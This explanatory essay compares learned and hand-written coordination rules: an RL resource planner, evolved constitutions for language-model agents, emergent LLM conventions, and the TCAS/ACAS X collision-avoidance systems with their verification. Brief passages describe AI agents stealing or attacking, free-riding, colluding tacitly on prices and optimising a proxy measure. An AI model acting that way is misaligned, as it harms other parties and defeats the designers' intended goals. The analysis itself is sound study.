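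The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) includes a screenshot of a game in which a shared pool shrinks by more than two-thirds in one round. The manager gives four players 50 units each, and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grow by a factor of 1.4 to 58.8. To keep the pool at 200 units, the players must return about 71 per cent (1/1.4) of what they receive. Each could therefore keep about 14 of the 50 units every round indefinitely, but anyone who keeps more earns more that round at the others' expense.

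The researchers began with hand-written rules that all use one formula:

e = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c/C

Here e is a player's allocation and R is the number of units in the pool. The player returned c units in the previous round, out of C returned by everyone. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If w is 1, each player gets a quarter of the pool. If w is 0, each player's share of the pool matches their share of the returns.

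Forty groups of people played under each of three weights, and none of the three worked well. Under equal shares, players could keep everything and still get a quarter of the pool, and only 5 per cent of games reached round 40 with all four players active. With the weight w at 0.5, 30 per cent did. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing in one round got nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again. Under this rule, 60 per cent of games reached round 40, but none with all four players active.

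To train a better manager, Koster and colleagues first built virtual players to stand in for people. They recorded 537 games and trained a network with a memory to predict what a player would return, given the current offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool. They kept four versions of this network, chosen because they earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under a rule that divided the pool at random. This selection favoured players who respond to sensible management.

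The planner was another network. It took the previous allocations, the previous returns and the pool as input, and calculated what fraction to give each player and what fraction to hold back. Training adjusted it 500,000 times to maximise the total that the virtual players kept over 40 rounds.

The researchers then put the planner in charge of 40 new groups of people. Players earned about 150 per cent more than under proportional shares, the best of the hand-written rules. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional shares. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. About 65 per cent of the games lasted to the end, 55 per cent of them with all four players. Simulations with the virtual players had produced similar results, which is good evidence that the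 virtual players resembled real ones.

Equality improved even though it wasn't part of the objective, because players with nothing can't refill the pool, so permanently excluding them lowers the group's earnings. Further equality reduces total earnings, though. In simulations for the preprint, the team added a penalty for inequality to the objective, and earnings fell as they increased the penalty.

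### From a network to a formula

The planner worked, but Koster and colleagues could not tell why from its weights, so they fed it false reports of the pool's size. When the report was a tenth of the true figure, the planner allocated much as the proportional rule does, and when the report was too high, it divided the pool more equally. When players returned little, it usually shut them out for one to five rounds, then made them a more generous offer that brought them back into the game.

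From this they built a simpler rule. They kept the original formula but let the weight depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k

A search over values of k with the virtual players found that 22 earned the most. People therefore chose the form of this distilled rule after studying the network, and a search chose its one number. With that number, anyone can work out an allocation:

| Units in the pool | Weight w | Player who returned nothing | Player who returned half the total |
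|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002 | 0.000006 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 75 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 86 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 80 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

A player who returned nothing gets almost nothing from a half-full pool, but about 15 units when the pool reaches 190. Players can return only whole units, so someone who receives less than one unit can't contribute. A player who returned nothing therefore can't contribute until the pool reaches about 169, where w × R/4 = 1. This delay is useful because a player who came back earlier would receive too little to make much difference.

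The formula also gives the biggest contributor a reason to prefer that the pool not quite fill, because a player who returned half the total gets 86 units from a pool of 180 but only 50 from a full one. A rule-setter can find this quirk with a calculator before anyone plays, but finding a similar one in the network would take many trial inputs and some luck.

In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, players earned more under both the formula and the planner than under proportional shares, with no significant difference between the two. Earnings were most equal under the formula. The team then trained new virtual players on 990 games and used them to train a second planner. Across 80 groups per rule, players earned somewhat more under this planner than under the formula, but their earnings were less equal. Choosing the formula may therefore mean somewhat lower earnings, but they would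 be more evenly divided and people could read the rule.

Players rated the formula clearly higher than the planner. They found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. However, they had read in the instructions that the formula's manager gave to everyone when flowers were plentiful and favoured those who returned most when flowers were scarce. They had read only that the planner aimed to make all players as much money as possible, a description that Koster and colleagues call "intentionally less informative". Each player also rated only the manager they had just played with, so nobody chose between the two.

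The ratings may therefore reflect the explanation more than the allocations. The formula's clearer explanation is partly a real advantage, since nobody can describe the network exactly in two sentences. But the researchers already knew that the planner shut out low contributors for a few rounds and then readmitted them, and they could have told the players that. A fairer test would give both groups equally helpful descriptions.

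All the players were people recruited online in Britain and the United States, so the formula has not been tested on AI agents. It may not work on them, because the training data recorded how people react when a manager cuts them off and invites them back. An agent that maximises its own payoff could work out that it will receive 50 free units whenever the others fill the pool, and so never return anything.

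Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, used a similar game with 50 simulated agents in a network, each sharing pools with its neighbours. These agents are much simpler than language models, as each tends to copy neighbours who earn more. A trained planner got nearly all of them to cooperate on one type of network, and the researchers distilled the planner into rules that depend on how much agents have and how many neighbours they share with.

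The planner failed in all eight training runs without example rules, and in all eight when it learned to imitate only equal and proportional sharing. When Oin and colleagues added a version of Koster's distilled rule as a third rule to imitate, seven of eight runs succeeded. A readable rule can therefore be a starting point for further optimisation as well as a result of it.

### Evolving a constitution

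An optimiser can also search through texts directly, without having to distil a network. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this with six language-model agents on a grid of 36 squares. One team of three needed 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needed 120 units of stone and 30 of gems to build a market. Each turn, an agent could take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had deposited least, so only two of the six could survive all 40 turns.

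The score was S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C, with a minimum of zero. P is the share of the two projects completed, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C measures attacks and thefts, reaching its maximum of 1 when there are ten. Since V can't exceed one-third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources. A language model received the current text with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote an improved version. The researchers ran each version in two simulations and kept the better ones. They maintained three separate populations of constitutions and copied the best between them every five rounds, so that one bad idea could not take over the whole search. After 23 rounds the search had produced its best text, whose seven rules apply in order of priority:

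1. Deposit any resource your team needs immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of the lowest teammate.
3. If you carry nothing your team needs, gather what it needs from your square.
4. Move towards the resource your team is shortest of.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a location only if it has at least two needed resources.
7. Do not attack or steal unless another agent attacks you in the same turn.

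Kumar and colleagues compared this text with three others, over ten runs each. The first was the adversarial starting point. The second was an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a brief explanation of what each meant in the game. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third in a single attempt, from a description of the game.

| Constitution | Projects completed | Agents surviving | Conflict | Score |
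|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

Agents under the helpful, harmless and honest text spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts. Some held wood that their team needed and announced where they had found it instead of depositing it. Under the evolved text, messages and gifts fell to 0.9 per cent of actions. When every agent deposits immediately, teammates can predict its next move without a message.

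Kumar and colleagues' comparison supports much less than their conclusion that evolved constitutions significantly outperform human-designed ones and that cooperative norms "can be discovered rather than prescribed". The evolved text had 23 rounds of corrections, while the human baseline had none. That baseline applies three general principles for assistants to the game. It tells agents to gather and deposit resources, but not when to deposit them or which to gather first. A person who watched one run would probably notice agents chatting while carrying wood, and add a rule that they must deposit it at once.

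Claude's attempt had disadvantages too. The paper states that Claude knew the objective, but the published prompt omits the scoring formula and states that the game has no explicit winner. The prompt also limits Claude to six rules, one fewer than the evolved text has. It states that an agent can carry only one resource at a time, whereas the paper's description of the game sets no limit. A fair comparison would give Claude the correct rules, the scoring formula and the same number of revisions as the evolved text.

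The objective already penalised conflict, and the optimiser saw the conflict rate after each trial, so the search did not discover peace on its own either. The full text of the seventh rule includes the reason for avoiding conflict, "Minimizing conflict protects score." The helpful, harmless and honest agents also had no conflict, so the evolved text's whole advantage over them comes from productivity. Any score that rewards productivity would therefore rank those two texts in the same order, so it means little that the ranking survived changes in the three weights.

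The evolved text is more permissive about harm than the human baseline, which forbade agents to harm one another in any circumstances. Its seventh rule allows an agent to retaliate. This made no difference in the ten runs because no agent attacked first. In an open environment, where a rival's agents might follow a different constitution or misread a move as an attack, the permission could start a feud. This risk would not have shown up in the simulation, because every agent followed the same constitution and ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

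The test was also not independent of the search, because two of the evolved text's ten runs came from the search that selected it, and the other eight used the same kind of game and the same model. The outcome depended on luck as well. Three single-population searches reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, so a rule-setter who ran only one might have ended up with a poor constitution.

The reported productivity doesn't fit the game as described. Six agents act for ten turns, then five agents for ten more, then four, then three, which gives at most 180 actions. If each action gathers one unit, as the paper states, the teams can't collect more than 180 of the 300 units they need, yet teams using the evolved constitution reportedly completed 91 per cent of the projects. Either agents can gather more than one unit at a time or the researchers calculated productivity in another way. The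 ranking could still hold under either explanation, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

It is still plausible that specific instructions in a clear order of priority worked better in this game than general principles, which agrees with the POLIS results on detailed instructions. The search also shows that a program can do the tedious part of drafting for about $50 to $100 in model fees per run.

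A rule-setter who can't express an objective as a score can use examples of correct decisions instead. In *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), several language-model agents divide the work of drafting rules. One applies the current rules to a batch of documents in which people have marked private information. Another examines the first agent's mistakes and decides whether to add, change or remove a rule, and two more write the new text. The system keeps a change only if it reduces the errors on that batch.

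With 160 training documents from each field, this multi-agent constitution learning produced nine readable rules on average. It scored 67.3 out of 100 on legal documents, against 57.3 for the best standard tagging program, but only 26.7 on medical records. Its rules tell one agent how to label text or call tools, and do not govern dealings among agents, despite the method's name. A landlord could still use the method by collecting a few hundred disputes that an experienced attendant had settled and searching for rules that reproduce the decisions. Those rules would reflect the attendant's value judgements and any favouritism.

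### Rules that nobody chose

Some learned rules have no designer and no group objective. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game, which researchers have long used to study how people come to agree on words. In each round, two randomly paired agents each pick a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. The game rewards them if they match and penalises them if they don't. The agents remember their past plays, but nobody tells them which word to use. Through these private interactions, the whole population comes to use the same word.

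Ashery and colleagues found that populations settled on some words more often than others even when single agents showed no initial preference. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* notes that a group can even agree on a word its members were unlikely to pick alone. A landlord who tested each firm's booking agent separately might therefore find no bias against furniture vans, but the agents could still develop a habit of sending them to the back.

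A small group can also change a convention by refusing to follow it. In controlled experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to make the rest switch, although other studies have put the figure between 0.3 and 40 per cent, depending on the convention. Ashery and colleagues found such tipping points among language models too. At the bay, a firm that ran enough of the booking agents could instruct them never to give way, and might in time change what everyone else's agents do.

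Critics have argued that the results are indistinguishable from data leakage, meaning that the models may have read about the naming game during training and be repeating what they read. They also call part of the result trivial, because after two agents match, the set-up removes the other words from their memory, so they pick the same word again. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that this memory rule is a standard part of the game and that the objection overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points.

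The reply answers the charge of triviality better than the charge of leakage, since a model might also have read about tipping points. The origin of a habit matters to a landlord mainly because it helps predict what agents will do elsewhere. If they agree only because they recognise a famous game, they may form no convention at an unfamiliar loading bay. Any convention they do form affects the furniture firm in the same way, whatever its origin.

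Such a convention does badly on most of the four tests. It has no official text, nobody receives complaints about it, and it can change without an announcement. It can also harm outsiders, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The landlord can improve matters by watching for the convention and then either banning it or writing it down as a rule of the bay, so that somebody is answerable for it.

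### How learning goes wrong

Training can succeed and still produce a bad rule if the objective is wrong. Thareja and colleagues warn that if their measure of success differs from what people actually want, the learned rules may improve only the measure. An objective also sets trade-offs that its designers may never have worked out. In the constitution experiment, a possibly fatal attack lowers the score by 0.02, apart from any effect on survival, and 12 units of wood raise it by the same amount. Attacks after the tenth add no further penalty.

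Rule-setters can check for this by calculating such trades before training and asking whether they would defend them in public. They can also look at who does worst under the learned rule, since an average hides how badly the furniture firm does.

Simulated participants can also mislead an optimiser. Imitating real people helps, but Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem. A designer needs realistic players to find a good rule, but the data on real players comes from an older and probably worse rule. The behaviour of drivers who have only known a queue, for example, shows little about how they would act under a booking system. Imitators can also miss sudden shifts by a whole group, such as the rush to buy telephones once enough other people have one.

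One remedy is to repeat the procedure. Researchers in one project began with a random rule for sharing money and recorded how people voted on it. They then trained models to imitate those people, trained a better rule, and tried that rule on new people. After about seven cycles, the learned rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Koster's team similarly retrained its planner on games played under the first version. However, each cycle needs a new group of people, and some of them have to live under early versions of the rule.

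Participants who adapt cause problems both during and after training. If the planner and the simulated players learn at the same speed, each keeps responding to behavior the other has already changed. *The AI Economist* describes this as a highly unstable learning problem. Designers can reduce the instability by letting the players adjust quickly to a fixed rule and changing the rule more slowly, after many groups have responded to it.

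After training, participants can look for weaknesses in the rule. Even the simulated taxpayers in *The AI Economist* learned to shift income between tax years to reduce their bills. Tacchetti and colleagues expect that someone could train a participant specifically to disrupt a learned rule, and they see no guarantee that the rule or the training process would withstand it. If firms know the landlord is recording their behaviour to train next year's rule, they could also send extra vans this year to make their needs look greater.

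People don't always adapt for the worse. When Koster and colleagues had the same groups play three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the second planner but fell under proportional shares. But those players had only about 80 rounds to look for a weakness. A parcel firm could run its booking agent through thousands of simulated mornings at the bay before sending any vans.

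## Predicting what the rule will do

The landlord can also run simulations before putting a rule in force, to learn what the rule will require and what effects it will have. Aviation engineers have had to make such predictions for two very different rules that do the same job. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose rules people wrote by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a table that a computer optimised.

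Both programs run on board the aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, they tell the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft carry such a program, their programs must coordinate on compatible manoeuvres, usually within the last minute before a possible collision.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS starts by extending both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close and too soon, it issues an instruction called a resolution advisory. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses the advisory in two steps. First it calculates where the aircraft would be if the pilot took five seconds to respond and then climbed, does the same for a descent, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. Then it issues the mildest advisory in that direction that leaves the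 required gap.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other, one 50 feet above the other, and will pass in 25 seconds. The required gap is 400 feet. In a standard climb or descent, the lower aircraft accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute. Allowing for the delay and about three seconds of acceleration, it would move roughly 460 feet up or down before the two pass. A descent would leave a gap of 510 feet and a climb only 410, so TCAS chooses a descent. It issues "Descend at 1,500 feet per minute" because "Do not climb" would leave a gap of just 50 feet and a descent at 2,500 feet per minute isn't needed.

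A reader can check that example by hand, but the full program has many exceptions. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes one. TCAS avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude, even if the resulting gap is smaller, as long as the gap reaches the required minimum. Other rules cover doubtful sensor readings and when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Several organisations built up this logic over decades, and by 2010 it contained rules "whose justification has been lost".

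An engineer can follow the code through one encounter, but the effect of an edit depends on its results across millions of encounters. If a threshold moves by two seconds, some advisories start later, the pilots maneuver differently, and other rules then apply to the new positions. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that a repair to one part of the logic had unforeseen effects on other parts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

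One of those changes dealt with a fault that contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, which killed 71 people. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their TCAS advisory to climb. The other crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. TCAS can reverse an advisory when both aircraft move the same way, but the old version's threshold for doing so was too high for aircraft that stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 7.1 lowered it, as FlightGlobal reported.

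EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) estimates the rate of such incidents at 4.7 per million flight hours, based on British Airways data from 2001 and 2002. It estimates the resulting collision risk at 2.2 per hundred million hours, which implies that about one incident in 210 would end in a collision. The rule had already been published, but reading it had not been enough to show what would happen when one crew disobeyed.

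### How a computer fills in the ACAS X table

The designers of ACAS X don't write down which advisory to give. They describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance, and a computer works out the advisories. The model has four parts:

- **States** describe the encounter. For vertical manoeuvres, they consist of the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
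- **Actions** are the available advisories, including none.
- **Probabilities** specify how each state may change in the next second. The other aircraft may speed up or slow down at random, and the pilot may respond late.
- **Costs** are high for a near mid-air collision and lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer then uses dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. In an invented example, the encounter has two steps, and the gap between the aircraft can be zero, one or two levels. If the gap is zero when the aircraft pass, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Each advisory to move away carries a penalty of 100 and has a 90 per cent chance of widening the gap by one level and a 10 per cent chance of changing nothing. Without an advisory, the gap narrows by one level 20 per cent of the time, widens by one 20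 per cent of the time and otherwise stays the same. If the gap is already zero, it widens 40 per cent of the time and otherwise stays the same.

One step before passing, with a gap of one level, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. An advisory has a cost of 100 and removes the risk, so the computer stores 100, the lower cost, as the value of that state. It then moves back a step and uses the stored values in place of the final outcomes. Two steps before passing, with the same gap, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 100. An advisory has an expected cost of 100 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 110, so waiting is better.

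| Steps before passing | Gap | Expected cost without an advisory | Expected cost with one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero | 600 | 200 | Advisory |
| 1 | One level | 200 | 100 | Advisory |
| 1 | Two levels | 0 | 100 | Wait |
| 2 | Zero | 160 | 210 | Wait |
| 2 | One level | 100 | 110 | Wait |
| 2 | Two levels | 20 | 100 | Wait |

If the designers cut the penalty for an advisory from 100 to 20, the same calculation also recommends an advisory two steps before passing when the gap is zero or one level. Changing that one number changes what the pilot hears in two states, even though the designers haven't written a new instruction for any state.

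The actual table stores a cost for every action in every state. In flight, ACAS X estimates the likely states from its sensors, averages each action's cost over them, and issues the advisory with the lowest average. Katz and colleagues show that the optimal policy sometimes waits, as in the example. If both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, an early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way, so it is better to wait and see whether the other aircraft ends up above or below.

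ACAS X is a learned rule because optimisation supplied its content. A computer calculated its lookup table from a probabilistic model that engineers wrote, rather than by training a neural network on experience, and the table doesn't change in flight. Anyone with the table and the exact inputs can look up the answer, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of entries and understand the rule as a whole. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected this in 2010 and argued that people would have to gain confidence in the method that generated the logic, as well as in the logic itself.

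### Which aircraft chooses first

If the two programs chose independently, both might choose "climb". TCAS and ACAS X avoid this with the same hand-written convention. Every aircraft's transponder has a fixed address, and the aircraft with the lower address chooses first. It sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the second aircraft picks from the advisories that remain. ACAS X applies the message by adding a very large penalty to every forbidden action.

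Katz and colleagues note that two aircraft could do better than this scheme if they shared all their measurements and optimised their moves together, but they would need more communication and would have trouble when the measurements were uncertain. The convention also lets an aircraft with the new system safely meet one with the old system, which will be necessary for many years. A learned rule that has to work alongside older agents can't easily replace the conventions those agents follow.

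Horizontal manoeuvres need more than a convention about which aircraft chooses first. If one aircraft is overtaking another, they should turn in opposite directions, but if they meet head-on, both should turn the same way, for example to the right. When their paths cross, the best combination is less obvious. The version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft therefore has a second table, optimised by computer, for the message that the first aircraft to choose sends to the other. People still fixed the order in which the aircraft choose.

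### Collision risk and alerts

Engineers compare the systems by their risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In simulations of American traffic, Holland and colleagues found a ratio of 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X, a reduction of 59 per cent. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions without a system, there would be 36 with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. Roughly eight of those 15 would be new ones that ACAS X caused by moving aircraft that would otherwise have passed farther apart.

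ACAS X also gave fewer advisories. The reduction is given as 59 per cent in the paper's summary but 50 per cent in one passage of the text. Advisories that required a climb or descent fell by 28 per cent, and reversals by about two-thirds. Much of the improvement came from traffic that was already safely separated. For example, when two level aircraft approach head-on, 500 feet apart vertically, TCAS always issues an advisory and ACAS X issues none.

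Holland and colleagues had tuned ACAS X themselves, so an assessment by another organisation is useful. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers simulated European encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It found about 60 per cent fewer advisories with the airliner version, ACAS Xa, but a smaller gain in safety than Holland and colleagues had found. The safety benefit was 16 to 24 per cent greater than that of TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47 per cent greater when one pilot did not. The two studies used different traffic models and versions of ACAS X, and either difference could explain the smaller gain.

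TCAS did better in some situations. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, it was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It also issued advisories in 97 per cent of very close encounters, against 85 per cent for ACAS Xa. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, the lack of an advisory did no harm, because it happened only when the aircraft were converging very slowly. A pilot used to TCAS might expect an advisory and wonder why none came, so EUROCONTROL recommended that training material mention this. FlightGlobal reported that the European regulator recommended allowing ACAS Xa without requiring airlines to install it.

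### Simulations, stress tests and flights

The reliability of these comparisons depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. For the American tests, engineers extracted encounters from nine months of radar records and fitted a statistical model to those encounters. The model captures relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The engineers could then generate millions of new encounters from the model and simulate each one with and without the system.

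Near-collisions are so rare that even millions of encounters may contain few of them. Katz and colleagues point out that reliably estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes billions of simulations. Testers can reduce that number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight in the estimate. If such encounters make up one in 10,000 real cases but half of the sample, each counts as 0.0002 of a case. A landlord could use the same method to study the rare mornings when four furniture vans arrive at once.

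Stress tests are used to find where a rule is weak. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) stress-tested TCAS, it varied the encounters to make the system fail and then studied the failures. The number of failures in such a test does not show how often the rule will fail in service. Designers can also use reinforcement learning to train a program to search for the most likely failures. Researchers first used this method on aircraft collision avoidance and have since tried it on language models.

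Testing changed ACAS X considerably. The first of nine versions that Holland and colleagues tuned had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, and in one simulated encounter it changed the direction of its orders ten times in 21 seconds. The pilots would have heard contradictory orders, and the aircraft would still have come too close. The designers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which in effect added a hand-written prohibition to the learned rule.

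The nine versions of ACAS X took 15 months, compared with nearly six years for the few edits in TCAS 7.1. That comparison overstates the advantage of ACAS X, because the six years included validation of a finished product, while the 15 months produced a prototype for flight trials. Still, the designers could state the behaviour they wanted, adjust a cost and have the computer revise the whole table. They then had to test the whole table again, since changing one cost can affect any entry.

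Flight trials revealed issues that simulation had missed. During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed performance problems and provided data to correct the simulator. Airline pilots then used the system across the United States for nine months of ordinary operations. Katz and colleagues report that these flights led to changes in the logic for traffic alerts, which warn pilots before any advisory, and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Neither trial could have measured collision risk, because collisions are far too rare to estimate their rate from a few hundred encounters or a few months of flights.

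### What formal proof found

Even a large simulation covers only the cases that someone ran, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that meets stated assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team and applied formal verification to an early version of the system, called run 13 (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

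Proving the table of advisories safe entry by entry was impractical, so researchers worked out a safe region for each advisory and compared the table with those regions. If the other aircraft is in the safe region and the pilot complies, there is no danger of a near-collision. For example, an aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute follows a curve and then a straight line upwards, and anything far enough below that path is safe. The researchers checked the regions with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They then searched the table for entries where the other aircraft was outside the safe region for the listed advisory, although another advisory would have been safe.

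In 2017, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues published results for all of run 13. The table had about 648 billion states, the product of 45 height differences, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 previous advisories, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles. A cluster of ten computers took around eight days to check them.

The first test covered the 196 billion states in which no earlier advisory was in force, and required each advisory to be safe even if the system never changed it. About 15 billion, or 8 per cent, failed. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. A second test, on all 648 billion states, allowed for one later advisory. Between 32 million and 899 million states failed, at most 0.14 per cent, depending on how quickly the pilot responded and how sharply the aircraft could accelerate. The table has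 as many entries for rare situations as for common ones, so these percentages are not failure rates in flight.

In one failure from the first test, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second while another, 600 feet above it, is descending at 25 feet per second. They will pass in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the first aircraft will be 560 feet above the second when they pass. Run 13 issued "do not climb". If the pilot levels off over about four seconds, the aircraft rises only 68 feet more while the other descends 500, which leaves about 30 feet between them. Unless a later advisory corrected this, following the rule would cause a near-collision that ignoring it would have avoided. The ACAS X team had already found the same behaviour by simulation and was correcting it.

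The check assumed perfect sensors and covered only the stored points, while ACAS X interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a test of the table, not a verification. The check also assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer dropped that assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make any move within set limits. They proved that an aircraft starting in certain regions always has a way to avoid collision, as long as it can outmanoeuvre the other one. Such a proof is more relevant to AI agents from rival firms, because a firm can't assume that its competitor's agent will keep behaving as it has.

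Researchers found worse problems when they compressed early tables into neural networks, which take up much less memory on small unmanned aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) did this with a simplified table of their own in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They divided the inputs into 42,032 small regions and searched each for an unsafe advisory where a safe one existed. They found such advisories in 3,957 of the regions, about 9.4 per cent.

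Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined 45 networks that replaced an early collision-avoidance table for unmanned aircraft. They worked backwards from collisions to see whether any ordinary encounter could lead to one. Even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance and another aircraft that flew straight, they usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back. They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. Each batch produced about 17 collisions when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but fewer than one batch in ten would be expected to produce any when the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.

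Both studies show that a compressed rule needs its own tests, but they concern prototypes, so they do not show that the ACAS X now in service is unsafe. A distilled rule also needs its own tests, because it may lose the rare choices that prevented accidents. However, Bak and Tran proved that a version of the networks with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, under the same favourable assumptions. An operator could use such a result to restrict a rule to the conditions in which it is known to work.

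### Putting a written limit on a learned policy

A rule-setter who can't predict every choice a learned policy will make may still be able to predict what it will never do. Shielding replaces any action outside a proven safe range with a permitted one. The policy can still optimize for comfort, speed or low cost within that range.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, illustrate this with a car that follows another. Their written limit always allows hard braking, but allows the car to hold its speed or accelerate only if the distance and speed make that safe. They prove that a car whose controller stays within the limit will never hit the car in front, however long the journey. From the proof they derive a formula that checks one proposed action at a time. A guard can apply this formula on the road, or engineers can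 prove before the journey that a particular network always satisfies it, so that the network never needs correcting. If that proof fails, their method can list the situations in which the network is unsafe, and engineers can retrain it or provide a backup for them.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, supplies such a limit for cars on public roads. Its rule for following another car sets this minimum distance:

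d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than rate B.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second. It needs another 124 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.3 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. Beyond that distance, the rule doesn't restrict the learned policy. Once the gap is down to 83 metres, the car must start braking within half a second.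 A passenger can therefore work out when the car has to brake without being able to predict how the network will otherwise drive.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 21 metres. If the rear car takes a full second to respond, the distance rises to 111 metres. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 139 metres. The formula doesn't provide that distance because it assumes that cars stop by braking. The proof is correct in every case, but it guarantees safety only when the cars' brakes and surroundings match its assumptions.

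Cautious numbers also have drawbacks. A gap of 83 metres at that speed is nearly three seconds of travel, and on a busy motorway another driver will soon move into it. The car must then brake to restore the gap, perhaps repeatedly. The road would also carry fewer cars if they all kept such a distance, so somebody has to decide how much traffic to give up for the distance an engineer calculates to be safe.

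A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Jeannin and colleagues found 11 to 14 billion states in which no available advisory passed even their second test. A shield that enforced this test couldn't permit any advisory in those states, so it would have to act before the aircraft reached them. When several agents have shields, their fallbacks must also be compatible, or they may all stop and wait for one another, like the robots that give way to the right.

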